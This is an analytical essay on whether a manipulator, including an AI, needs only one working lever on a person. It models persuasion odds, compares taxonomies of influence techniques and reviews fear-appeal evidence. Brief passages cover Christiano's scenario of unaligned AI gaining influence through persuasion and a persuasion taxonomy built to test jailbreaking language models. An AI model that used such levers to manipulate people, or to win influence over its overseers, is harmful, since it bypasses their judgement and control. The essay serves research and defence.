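# Is one weakness enough? Human susceptibility to persuasion and the advantage of an AI manipulator

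## The argument that one weakness is enough

The single-flaw argument holds that a manipulator needs to find only one thing that works on a person, while anyone protecting that person has to guard against everything that might work. The argument has drawn attention in debates about artificial intelligence because an AI system could try many approaches on many people at little cost.

Suppose a caller wants a woman named Maria to move her savings into a new fund. He first tries to frighten her by warning that her bank may not survive the year, but she has heard this before and ignores it. He then flatters her by saying that clients with her eye for money rarely settle for an ordinary savings account, which she finds faintly embarrassing. Finally, he mentions that most of her colleagues moved their money last month, and she signs. The caller succeeded even though Maria resisted two of his three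 approaches, because he needed only one to work.

Fear, flattery and the example of colleagues are levers. A lever is any feature of a message, setting or relationship that can shift what a person believes or does, so a default option on a web form counts as one too. Stated in full, the argument has five premises:

1. There are many levers.
2. Each lever works on some people some of the time.
3. A manipulator can cheaply find the lever that works on a given person.
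4. One success is enough.
5. The defender must guard against each lever separately.

Premises 1 and 2 make it likely that almost everyone has some lever that would move them. Premise 3 says the manipulator can find that lever, premise 4 that the manipulator can then stop, and premise 5 that the defender's work grows with every lever on the list. But the premises can be true and still too weak to support the conclusion. If each lever moves one person in a thousand, premise 2 is true, but the caller will run out of levers, or Maria will hang up, long before he reaches the right one. Premise 4 depends on what the manipulator wants. A caller who wants Maria's signature can stop once she signs, but a campaign that wants her vote in November needs her to still agree with it then. As for premise 5, a rule never to sign anything on the day of the offer would have stopped all three approaches, and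 Maria wouldn't have needed to know which lever the caller was using.

### Where the argument comes from

The reasoning is familiar from computer security as the maxim "Attackers just need one vulnerability, defenders need to be perfect." Gaynor words it this way in *The worst truism in information security* and thinks it may be the most repeated truism in the field. The IRA made a similar point in 1984, after it bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying and failed to kill her. Its statement to her, reprinted in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, read "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* restates the maxim for the age of AI: the attacker needs one working path to an objective, and the defender has to block every path to every objective. It adds that the advantage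 may shift to defenders as they set up more boundaries inside their systems and use AI to reduce the number of vulnerabilities.

Not all security specialists accept the maxim. Gaynor objects that it treats systems as either secure or insecure, and counts any system with a single vulnerability as insecure. Every large system has vulnerabilities, so every large system would be insecure, and the label would no longer distinguish careful designs from careless ones. The same problem arises with people. If one exploitable weakness makes a person manipulable, then presumably everyone is manipulable, and we still don't know how often manipulation succeeds, how much effort it takes, or what its consequences are.

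TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) reverses the maxim. An intruder may need only one victim to get into a company's network, but once inside he leaves many kinds of traces, and the defender needs to detect only one to start a response. A fraudulent pitch can leave traces too. Maria might have noticed that the caller wouldn't give a number she could ring back. How much this helps depends on timing. An intruder in a network often has more to do after breaking in, which gives the defender a chance to detect him, while Maria's caller has nothing left to do once she signs.

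The other source is a debate in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. In 2019 Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, asked what would happen if unaligned AI, AI with goals that humans don't share, controlled 1% of the world's resources and humans controlled the other 99%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. That influence has to be flexible because the humans don't yet know what they want in the long run and will need to decide later how to use it.

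If the assumption holds, humans can expect to keep roughly their 99%. Christiano lists eleven ways it might fail, and two of them concern manipulation. He calls the first "persuasion as fragility". If an AI takes its goals from whatever Paul wants, Paul is a weak point, because an adversary can redirect the AI by changing what he wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only in tightly controlled settings. Christiano doubts that people would accept this, because cutting off human contact is a much greater sacrifice than staying away from physical danger.

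Christiano considers the second, "asymmetric persuasion", more important, partly because it matters even before powerful AI exists. Some conclusions may be easier to persuade people of than others. He imagines a world in which a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" wins converts more easily than subtler human values do. People who hold the simple ideology could then use persuasion as a strategy that people with subtler values couldn't copy. He also considers a brute-force search that finds an argument able to convince someone of that ideology, and says he wouldn't take the person's agreement as a sign that all was well.

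Christiano credits the point about asymmetric persuasion to Wei Dai, who developed it in the comments under the essay. Dai argued that human users make all kinds of mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and that an AI that defers to its user will respect those mistakes while unaligned AIs will be around to exploit them. For example, people may fail to understand a complex strategy, and then they can't steal it. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may see that the program is taking the better positions but can do nothing about it except let a program of their own choose every move. Christiano replied that the human side's AI wouldn't need to watch and copy its rival, because it could use an equally good procedure for finding strategies. He shared part of the worry, though, and was particularly concerned about people handing their resources to an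 unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Overall, he concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on, and that in practice a majority can often just stop a minority from doing harm.

The security maxim and the alignment debate describe different asymmetries. The maxim is about the number of tries, because the attacker can fail repeatedly and the defender can't fail once. Christiano's asymmetry is about which conclusions it is easiest to talk people into, and it would exist even if each side had a single attempt. The single-flaw argument combines the maxim's structure (premises 4 and 5) with the alignment debate's idea of a machine that searches for whatever works on a particular mind (premise 3). Christiano offered that search as a thought experiment and gave no evidence that it would succeed.

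### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

People call many different tactics manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who has failed to give Tonya convincing reasons for doing what he wants. It lists ten other tactics he could try, including charming her, making her feel guilty, nagging, threatening to sulk, dwelling on something she fears, and getting her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Philosophers usually distinguish such tactics from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which interferes with their options, as a mugger does by threatening to hurt people who keep their wallets. Deception, which means causing a false belief, overlaps with manipulation but doesn't cover all of it, since nagging may involve no falsehood.

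A definition that fits the whole list has been hard to find. Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason, typically because the target doesn't notice it. This covers framing effects, such as when a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate that would put patients off, but it misses nagging, which is easy to notice. Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery that plants a faulty belief, emotion or reason, which peer pressure doesn't obviously do. Accounts based on pressure short of coercion handle nagging and peer pressure well but leave out simple misdirection. Robert Noggle has tried to unite the trickery and pressure accounts by arguing that both trickery and pressure lead people to make a mistake, which in the case of pressure is acting against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient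 conditions will ever capture the concept.

A rougher definition is enough for judging evidence. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, including by wearing them down until they act against it. Persuasion is broader and covers both manipulation and giving reasons.

On these definitions, whether a lever is manipulative depends on how it is used. The caller's warning gives Maria an excellent reason to move her money if her bank really is about to fail, but he has deceived her if he made it up. Her colleagues' choice of the fund is weak evidence in its favour, if they did choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body appeal to fear but don't seem obviously manipulative. So an experiment that finds fear effective doesn't by itself show that people are easy to manipulate,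 because some of them may have responded to a good reason.

True statements can be a borderline case as well. Suppose the caller gives Maria five accurate facts in favour of the fund and leaves out a sixth, that it charges a heavy fee for early withdrawal. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, works through an example of this type, in which Anna and Bob discuss abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her pro-choice position. She thinks the facts would mislead him, so she keeps them to herself. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

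- Anna is trying to persuade Bob of a thesis.
- She sincerely believes the thesis and thinks it justified.
- She knows of a true fact that Bob might take as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately withholds the fact for that reason.
- Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Most of the difficult cases depend on what Bob expects. People expect salespeople and politicians to argue one side, so a caller who openly works for the fund doesn't meet Breakey's definition when he keeps quiet about the fee. He would meet it with the same silence if he posed as a neutral adviser and sincerely believed in the fund. Leading with the strongest points, or running out of time, doesn't count as suppression. Breakey adds that conduct outside the definition can still be wrong. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that picks its facts to suit one side comes closer to manipulation than a salesman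 who does so, at least when its users take it for a neutral reference work.

### How researchers measure an effect

To test whether a persuasion tactic works, researchers estimate what would have happened without it by using a control group of similar people who don't receive the message. Suppose a researcher splits 1,000 savers at random into two halves. In the half that gets a caller's pitch, 12% move their money. In the half that gets no call, 9% move their money anyway. The estimated effect of the pitch is therefore 3 percentage points, but without the control group the researcher would have credited it with all 12.

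The difference between the halves is 3 percentage points (pp), not 3 per cent, because going from 9% to 12% is a rise of a third. Researchers also use percentage points for average opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. If agreement with a statement averages 50 in the control group and 54 among people who read a message, the effect is 4 pp. The effect would be the same if every reader shifted by 4 points or if one in ten shifted by 40 and the rest didn't move. Premise 2 is compatible with both patterns, but a manipulator who can pick targets would much prefer the second.

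Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect size, written d. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average with the message − average without it) / standard deviation

With averages of 54 and 50 and a standard deviation of 20, d is 4/20, or 0.2. If opinions were less scattered, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 4-point shift would give a d of 0.4. At a d of 0.2, the two groups overlap almost entirely. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the message would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

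Many figures in persuasion research come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies. Suppose 40 studies of one lever give an average d of 0.30. With that many studies, the average may be fairly certain, say between 0.23 and 0.37. The true effects can still vary a great deal between studies, because the audiences, topics and wordings differ. If the standard deviation of the true effects is 0.2, the effect in the next study will probably lie between about −0.1 and 0.7. This wider range is the prediction interval. It includes values below zero, so in some settings the lever would push people away from the intended view.

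The prediction interval is more useful than the other range to a manipulator about to try the tactic in a new setting. But it describes how the average effect varies between settings, so it doesn't give the odds that any one person will respond. Even where the average effect is clearly positive, Maria may not respond.

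## Whether one failed defence is a total failure

If Maria ignores the first lever, the caller can try a second and a third. How much this helps him depends on how her defences are arranged. A weakest-link system fails as soon as any one part fails. In a layered defence, an attack must pass several barriers in turn, so one failed barrier isn't enough to let it through. Premises 4 and 5 treat a person as a weakest-link system.

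The term comes from economics. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied how communities provide public goods such as flood protection. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer pointed out that it sometimes gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. In other cases only the largest contribution counts, because one person's success is enough for everybody.

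Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same distinction to computer systems and illustrated it with city walls. A city with a single wall is only as safe as the wall's lowest point, while the safety of a city with several walls depends on the highest one. Varian showed that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join it, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome, and the system's reliability then depends on that person. He added that many real systems mix the two types.

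In the single-flaw argument, the caller can try fear, flattery and the example of colleagues in turn, and he needs only one that Maria is bad at resisting. But if she also refuses to sign anything on the day of an offer, and her bank holds large transfers overnight, he still has to get past those two defences.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models the single wall mathematically. An attacker and a defender each divide limited resources among a set of vulnerabilities, and the attacker wins by breaching any one of them. The attacker's best strategy is to put everything into one vulnerability chosen at random, while the defender has to protect them all equally. With 20 vulnerabilities, a defender with less than 20 times the attacker's resources will lose more than half the time. This result quantifies premise 5 and holds when every vulnerability is equally exposed, which the paper treats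 as an extreme case. Other researchers have since modelled systems that keep working as long as the defender holds certain combinations of parts.

### Twenty levers that each work 5% of the time

Suppose a manipulator has n levers, and each works on a given person with probability p. If the levers are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one works is therefore

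1 − (1 − p)^n

With 20 levers that each work 5% of the time, this comes to 64%, and with 60 it comes to 95%. The result depends heavily on p, though. If each lever moves one person in a thousand, 20 levers succeed only 2% of the time, and the manipulator would need more than a thousand to reach 64%.

Whether the levers' effects are independent matters just as much. An experiment might show that each lever moves 5% of people without showing whether it is the same 5% every time. The table shows four populations in which each of the 20 levers, tested alone, would move 5% of people.

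| How people respond to the 20 levers | Share of people whom at least one lever moves |
|---|---|
| The same 5% of people respond to every lever and nobody else responds to any | 5% |
| A tenth of people respond to each lever half the time, and the rest never respond | 10% |
| Everyone has an independent 5% chance of responding to each lever | 64% |
| Each lever works on a different 5% of people | 100% |

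The last row shows the world suggested by the single-flaw argument, in which everyone has a personal weak spot and the manipulator only has to find it. In the first row, some people are gullible and most aren't, so a manipulator who has failed once gains nothing by trying again. Experiments that try only one lever on each person can't distinguish these worlds. Researchers would have to try several levers on the same people.

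In the second row, the caller's first lever has a 5% chance of working on Maria. If it fails, the chance for his next lever drops to 2.6%, and if that fails too, the chance for the third drops to 1.4%. The chances drop because each failure makes it more likely that she is one of the people who never respond, not because he has annoyed her or put her on her guard.

### The price of a failed attempt

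Maria can also hang up. Let c be the probability that a failed attempt ends the contact. In each round the lever works with probability p. If it fails, the caller gets another round with probability (1 − c), and he is then back where he started. His overall chance of success, P, therefore satisfies

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)P

which gives

P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))

If Maria never hangs up, c is zero and P is 100%, so a caller with unlimited tries eventually succeeds. With p at 5% and a 10% chance that she hangs up after each failure, the caller gets about seven attempts on average and P falls to 34%. If the chance of hanging up is 30%, the caller gets about three attempts and P falls to 15%.

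This weakens premise 1 considerably. If Maria has a 10% chance of hanging up after each failed lever, a caller with 20 levers succeeds 33% of the time. Unlimited levers would add only about one more percentage point, because she has usually hung up before he reaches the end of his list. He would do better to find a stronger lever, or one that doesn't put her off when it fails.

A failed attempt can also hurt a manipulator's later chances without ending the contact. RAND's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Public Communication Campaigns* (2021) notes that negative advertisements tend to cause a backlash against the sender when people know who the sender is. Suppose Maria never hangs up but trusts the caller less after each failure, so that each new lever is a fifth less likely to work than the last. If the first has a 5% chance, the caller has only a 22% chance of ever succeeding, even with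 unlimited attempts. But a caller who can return under a new name avoids both the lost contact and the lost trust.

Manipulation also takes resources. In one example from *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), each attempt to break into a system costs the attacker $10,000 and a successful breach is worth $100,000. An attempt with less than a 10% chance of success would lose money on average. In the model, attackers don't bother with systems below a certain level of vulnerability, so a defender can be safe without being perfect. But when a system starts out very vulnerable (above about 80% in the example), completely deterring the attacker costs too much, and the defender does best to spend nothing on defence.

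Varian reached a similar result by comparing each side's cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible. Maria's position is good by this measure because hanging up takes almost no effort and her savings are at stake.

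AI could make each attempt take so little effort that it could be worth trying levers that work once in a thousand times, which a human caller would never bother with. This doesn't change c, however, because Maria can hang up on a machine as easily as on a person. c falls only if the AI is also better at keeping her on the line. A manipulator who doesn't care whom he catches can move on to someone else when she leaves, and the formula for 20 levers then applies to 20 people.

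### McGuire's chain of steps

Psychologists who study persuasion have often started from the opposite assumption, that a single failure defeats the persuader. The social psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into steps that a person has to complete in order. His 1969 version, which *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects* lists among many similar models, has six steps, which in plain words are exposure, attention, comprehension, acceptance, retention and action. He later expanded the list to twelve, which The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* sets out, including recalling the message when it becomes relevant, deciding on the basis of it, and making the new position part of oneself. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so a campaign that everybody notices will still fail if nobody understands it.

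Each added step now lowers the persuader's chance of success, because the probabilities multiply. If 80% of the people who reach each step complete it, 0.8^6, or 26%, of the original audience remain after six steps and 7% after twelve. If half complete each step, 1.6% remain after six. The steps don't have to be independent for this calculation to hold, because each percentage is a share of the people who completed the previous step.

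McGuire's chain helps explain why a message that seems persuasive can change little behaviour, and McGuire (1999), in *Developing Effective Persuasion Campaigns*, referred to "the modest evidence for mass media impact". But the chain overstates the difficulty if people can skip steps. The review *How advertising works* found little support for any fixed sequence of effects. When a purchase matters little to them, people may buy first and form an opinion afterwards. Psychologists have also had trouble showing that people need to remember a message's arguments to change their minds, which casts doubt on retention as a separate step. A persuader who needs only exposure, attention and action, at 50% each, succeeds with 12.5% of people, compared with 1.6% for the full chain.

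The chain and the list of levers can both be right, because they describe different parts of the process. The chain gives the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the earlier formulas give the chance of success over repeated attempts. At 1.6% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 27%. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the contact, the manipulator succeeds only 14% of the time, even with no limit on attempts.

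Some steps are also common to every attempt. If Maria answers calls from unknown numbers only half the time, a caller who can ring her once has at most a 50% chance of persuading her, however many tactics he has ready.

### When barriers fail together

For Maria, McGuire's steps are a layered defence, since the persuader has to get past all of them. Barriers that she or other people add on purpose work the same way. Suppose her own suspicion, a call to her daughter and a check by her bank would each miss 20% of fraudulent offers. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of the offers get past all three. If all three miss the same offers, perhaps because they rely on the fund's forged licence, 20% get through and the second and third barriers add nothing.

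Independent levers therefore help the manipulator, who needs only one to work, while independent barriers help Maria, who needs only one to hold.

Extra barriers can even make a system less reliable, as Cheng (2005) showed in *Redundancy and Reliability*, because people leave the work to each other. Suppose one careful checker misses 10% of bad offers. Two equally careful checkers whose mistakes are independent would together miss 1%. If each relaxes because the other is there and misses 40%, together they miss 16%, which is worse than one careful checker alone.

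### A clicked link and a political belief

The single-flaw argument best fits a fraudulent email with a link. If the recipient clicks and types her password into a fake page, the attacker has it. She needn't remember the message the next day or change her mind about anything, so most of McGuire's later steps don't apply. A failed email also does the sender little harm. Someone who ignores a fake parcel notice on Monday can still receive a fake invoice on Tuesday from an address she has never seen, and she has no particular reason to connect the two. So c is close to zero, and the chance that at least one email succeeds grows with repeated attempts.

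Even when someone clicks a phishing link and gives away her password, the failure is total only if no other safeguard protects the account. If logging in also requires a code from her phone, the stolen password may be useless. A person either clicks or doesn't, but the resulting loss depends on how many safeguards remain.

Political beliefs are different because people hold them to a degree. *Belief Formation Organization and Change Cognitive and Motivational Influences* (Wyer, 2005) treats a belief as an estimate of the probability that something is true. Suppose Tom thinks it 60% likely that a proposed bridge would be worth its cost, and an advertisement lowers this to 56%. The advertisement has worked, but Tom still favours the bridge. It's unclear whether the manipulator has had the "one success" of premise 4, because changing Tom's vote requires pushing his estimate below some lower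 level, which may take several successes.

Tom's belief is also connected to his other beliefs. If he favours the bridge because he sits in traffic every morning and trusts the engineer who designed it, an advertisement about cost leaves both reasons in place. Other people can argue back, too. His neighbour may tell him that the advertisement's figures were wrong, and the campaign for the bridge can run its own advertisements.

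A small calculation shows how much this last point matters. Suppose that each week a campaign wins over 5% of the people who disagree with it. If nobody ever changes back, it will eventually win over everyone, as in the case where Maria never hangs up. Now suppose that each week a share r of the people it has won change back. The campaign stops growing when it loses as many people as it gains, which happens when the share it holds is

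5% / (5% + r)

If 5% change back each week, the campaign ends up with half the population, and if 20% do, it ends up with a fifth, however long it continues. The evidence on how long persuasion lasts bears on how quickly people really change back. But if people can change back at all, the manipulator has to keep succeeding.

A deadline can make a false belief more like a click, because people can't undo what they did while they believed it. If a false story appears on the eve of an election, people only have to believe it until the polls close, since they can't change their votes after it is disproved. The same is true when a belief leads to another irreversible decision, such as handing control of their resources to an AI, which was one of Christiano's worries.

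### Which facts decide between the models

How far people's responses overlap is the most useful thing to know about the levers when deciding which model fits a given case. If those who resist fear also tend to resist flattery and the example of others, a long list of levers gives a manipulator little more chance of success than a short one. The consequences of failure also matter, because a manipulator who loses contact or the person's trust after a few attempts cannot use the rest of the list. Whether the harm can be reversed determines whether the manipulator can stop after succeeding. The single-flaw argument is close to correct when levers work independently, failed attempts go unnoticed and the harm is permanent.

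Maria's caller can't stop when she signs unless the money leaves her account immediately. If the contract gives her two weeks to cancel, he has to keep her convinced for two weeks, during which she may talk to her daughter, read about the fund or lose interest.

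## How many ways of influencing people there are

The first premise of the single-flaw argument is that there are many ways to influence people. Researchers have been listing them for decades, but the lists vary widely in length. The psychologist Robert Cialdini names seven principles, while *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) lists 42 techniques that people use on each other in conversation. Lists of cognitive biases, which are regular errors in judgement, are longer still. *Relevance theory for mapping cognitive biases in fact-checking* cites a review that began with 221 of them.

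| List | Year | Entries | How the compilers made it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marwell and Schmitt | 1967 | 16 | Derived techniques from a theory of social power | Studying how people get others to comply |
| Cialdini | 1984 | 6, later 7 | Observed salespeople and fundraisers at work and drew on experiments | Explaining to general readers why people say yes |
| Kellermann and Cole | 1994 | 64 | Merged more than 820 strategies from the academic literature | Putting earlier lists in order |
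| Pratkanis | 2007 | 107 | Collected tactics from published research | Giving researchers an index of tactics |
| Stajano and Wilson | 2011 | 7 | Analysed scams that a BBC television series had re-enacted | Helping engineers design secure systems |
| Michie and colleagues | 2013 | 93 | Had experts agree on labels and definitions | Describing behaviour-change programmes consistently |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2024 | 40 | Drew on the research literature | Testing whether persuasion gets language models to break their rules |
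| Muir and colleagues | 2025 | 42 | Reviewed the literature and took techniques from 34 articles | Covering any conversation between two people |
| Biases in the fact-checking review | 2024 | 221 | Collected biases from the scientific literature | Finding biases that affect judgements of truth |

### What the lists contain

Marwell and Schmitt illustrated their techniques with a parent who wants a teenager called Dick to study. The parent can promise him a bigger allowance, forbid him the car, remind him of what the family has sacrificed for his education, or tell him that someone as mature as he is would naturally want to study. They called the last of these positive altercasting. In negative altercasting, the parent tells Dick that only a childish person wouldn't study. Critics found the list too dependent on context. Others objected to starting from theory at all. *A Multidimensional Scaling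 Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) argued that a list built from messages people write themselves is more valid and reliable.

Cialdini studied professional persuaders and originally identified six principles: reciprocity (people return favours), commitment and consistency, scarcity, liking, authority and social proof (people are influenced by what others do). He later added unity, the feeling of sharing an identity with the persuader. Frank Stajano, a security researcher, and Paul Wilson, who staged the scams for the BBC series The Real Hustle, drew up a partly similar list by studying scams. Their "herd" principle resembles social proof and their "social compliance" principle resembles authority, but they also included distraction, which has no counterpart among Cialdini's seven.

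Anthony Pratkanis's 107 tactics are much more specific. One is to improve an offer before the customer answers, and another is to add an unattractive option so that a similar one looks better. Kellermann and Cole's 64 strategies are broader. Kellermann later gave some of them conversational names, such as "It's Up To You" and "This Is The Way Things Are" in *Persuasion strategies for litigators and negotiators*, which compares how lawyers argue in litigation and negotiation.

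The list by Susan Michie and colleagues comes from health psychology. According to *Behaviour change techniques in brief interventions*, it sorts 93 techniques into 16 clusters, including goals and planning, social support, identity, and reward and threat. Some would suit a salesman, such as "credible source" and "social reward", both of which *Digitally Delivered Interventions to Improve Nutrition Behaviors* found in programmes for people with diabetes. Others, such as setting goals and monitoring one's own behaviour, need the target's cooperation, so they're of little use to a caller whom Maria doesn't trust. The list isn't final. Corker, Marques and colleagues (2023), in *Behaviour change techniques taxonomy v1*, reported users' feedback on it, and Marques, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *The Behaviour Change Technique Ontology*, rebuilt it as an ontology, a classification that also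 specifies how its entries relate.

Muir and colleagues screened 2,129 records and kept techniques that appeared in several kinds of conversation. When they applied the list to 12 transcripts, they found pressure only in the one that recorded online grooming. They then asked 164 people in the UK to rate 40 of the techniques on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. Presenting logical reasons averaged 1.92 and threats averaged 6.60. Only 12 of the 40 averaged 4 or more, so the participants rated most of the techniques as milder than manipulation. They judged the techniques without context, though, and even a friendly remark can be used to commit fraud.

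### Why the counts differ

The counts differ partly because some lists divide techniques more finely than others. Marwell and Schmitt's 16 techniques include four pairs of opposites, such as positive and negative altercasting. Counting each pair as one technique gives 12. The psychologist David Buss started with 82 acts of influence in close relationships and reduced them to 12 factors using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Kellermann and Cole merged published strategies into a list with about one entry for every 13 originals.

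Entries also overlap. For example, the British tax authority once tested different reminder letters on people who were late paying their tax. In one version, it told them that nine out of ten people in the UK pay on time and that they were in the small minority who hadn't yet paid.

On Cialdini's list, the letter's wording is social proof. Marwell and Schmitt have no entry for what other people do, so their nearest matches are moral appeal (telling people that refusing is wrong) and negative esteem (warning them that people they value will think less of them). On Muir and colleagues' list, the letter refers to a social norm, may apply peer pressure, and presents information if its figure is accurate. Pooling the three lists gives six techniques in one short message. The choice of label also affects how bad the letter looks. Muir and colleagues' participants rated referring to social norms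 at 3.50, on the persuasion side of the scale, and peer pressure at 4.87, on the coercion side.

Entries also overlap within a single list. Zeng and colleagues separate expert endorsement from authority endorsement, and social proof from injunctive norms, which concern what other people approve of. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) used their 40 techniques to label explanations that language models wrote for second-best answers to common-sense questions. Of GPT-4's 100 explanations, 78 used logical appeal, 53 storytelling and 46 evidence-based persuasion. These counts total 177, which means many explanations had more than one label. Several other techniques, such as public commitment and social punishment, didn't appear.

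The lists also mix techniques with the processes that are supposed to make them work. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the persuader makes a small request and follows it with a larger one. Commitment and consistency is one explanation of its success, because a person who has agreed once may want to stay consistent. But psychologists have also suggested that people who agree come to see themselves as helpful, or that the first request reminds them of a norm of helping. Psychologists also disagree about why door-in-the-face works. In this technique, the persuader opens with a request so large that the person will refuse it, then asks for something smaller. The person may feel guilty about refusing twice, or may feel obliged to answer one concession with another. A list that includes both techniques and processes can count the same influence twice, and counting only techniques doesn't show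 how many processes there are.

Biases pose a different problem, because a bias is an error and a persuader still needs a tactic to exploit it. The spotlight effect, for example, leads people to overestimate how much others notice them. Maria's caller might use it by hinting that her colleagues have been wondering why she hasn't invested, but he would have to think of that himself. A list of 221 biases therefore doesn't show that there are 221 ways to influence people.

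### Whether a few processes explain the long lists

In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) try to shorten the list of biases. They trace 17 of them to six fundamental beliefs, including "I am good" and "My experience is a reasonable reference", combined with confirmation bias, the tendency to process information in line with what one already believes. They stress that confirmation bias doesn't require a wish to reach a particular conclusion, since it also appears when people have no stake in the answer.

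On one account, the belief "I make correct assessments of the world" underlies two biases that researchers had studied separately. Suppose two people on opposite sides of a dispute watch the same news report. Each believes their own view is accurate, so each thinks the report favours the other side. This is the hostile media bias. The same belief leads each of them to think that bias mainly affects other people, which is the bias blind spot. If the account is right, one process produces both kinds of judgement.

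The theory can be tested. If it is right, people with a strong form of one bias should tend to have strong forms of the others that rest on the same belief, and deliberately looking for evidence against that belief should weaken all of them. The psychologist Stewart-Williams considers the theory a rough but promising sketch. Oeberst and Imhoff explicitly leave out the heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1974. These include some of the best-known biases, such as anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it.

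Some evidence points away from a single process. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* examined anchoring, framing, the certainty effect (overvaluing a sure outcome) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). People who were more susceptible to one were not similarly susceptible to another, and the paper concluded that several psychological processes were involved. This supports the idea that people have different weak spots, which the single-flaw argument needs. But it isn't a direct test of Oeberst and Imhoff, because only outcome bias is among their 17 biases. Short decision tasks can also measure individuals so imprecisely that a real correlation goes undetected.

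A second difficulty is that confirmation bias may not be universal. *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating* (2026) followed people's impressions over several days as they received positive and negative information. The researchers had publicly registered the prediction that confirmation bias would dominate, but the ratings fitted better with contrast bias, in which information that clashes with an earlier impression gets extra weight. The researchers built the contrast-bias model after seeing the data, so it needs a fresh test, but their registered prediction still failed.

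Simon and Read (2023) offered a competing reduction in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*. They called bias research "disjointed, incomplete, and undertheorized" and proposed that people adjust beliefs, evidence and goals until they fit together. The adjustment can run in either direction. If Maria trusts the caller and then reads a complaint about his fund, she may dismiss the complaint, as Oeberst and Imhoff would expect, or she may trust him less. In *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025) treated their own account as a special case of Simon and Read's that mainly applies when the existing belief is strong. Even researchers who want fewer categories can thus end up with two names for much the same process, and the 2025 paper warned of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two labels refer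 to two different things.

The NESS's *Unifying Cognitive Biases* (2023) compares the dispute to the one in medicine between lumpers, who put similar cases into one category and can miss important details, and splitters, who give each variation its own category and can end up with a mess. Cialdini does some of both. He keeps his seven principles but groups them by motive, following a model by his colleague Gregory Neidert. Reciprocity, liking and unity build a relationship, social proof and authority reduce uncertainty, and consistency and scarcity move people to act. The grouping helps a persuader choose what to try at each stage, but it doesn't show that liking and reciprocity work through the same process.

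### Two names for one process

Most published groupings of influence techniques don't show whether people who resist one technique also resist the others. Marwell and Schmitt found five clusters among their 16 techniques by asking students how likely they would be to use each one, so the clusters describe which techniques persuaders prefer rather than how their targets respond.

Suppose a list contains 63 ways of influencing people, and each has a 5% chance of working on a given person. If all 63 are independent, the chance that at least one works is 96%. But if the list is really seven independent processes with nine versions each, and anyone who resists one version of a process resists the other eight, the manipulator has only seven chances and the figure falls to 30%.

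The truth may lie between these extremes, because a better version can succeed where a clumsy one failed. Suppose a tenth of people are open to any given process and each version works on those people half the time. Every entry still has a 5% success rate when tested alone, but the chance that at least one of the 63 works is now 52%. If Maria had ignored the news about her colleagues, the caller could have told her that nine in ten clients of her age choose the fund. That might work if she just doesn't care what her colleagues do. If she doesn't care what anybody else does with their money, it would fail too, because both messages rely on social proof.

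## How strongly and reliably each way works

The single-flaw argument usually includes five ways to influence people: emotion, cognitive biases, social proof, fatigue and appeals to identity. Premise 2 is that each of them works on some people some of the time. Researchers have tested all five, and the results differ widely. Anchoring, a cognitive bias, shifts people's estimates in almost every laboratory that tests it, while large experiments on mental fatigue have found effects close to zero.

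### Fear

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. The studies compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect size was d = 0.29, with a confidence interval (the range of plausible values for the average) from 0.22 to 0.35. At that size, a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than one who didn't about 58% of the time.

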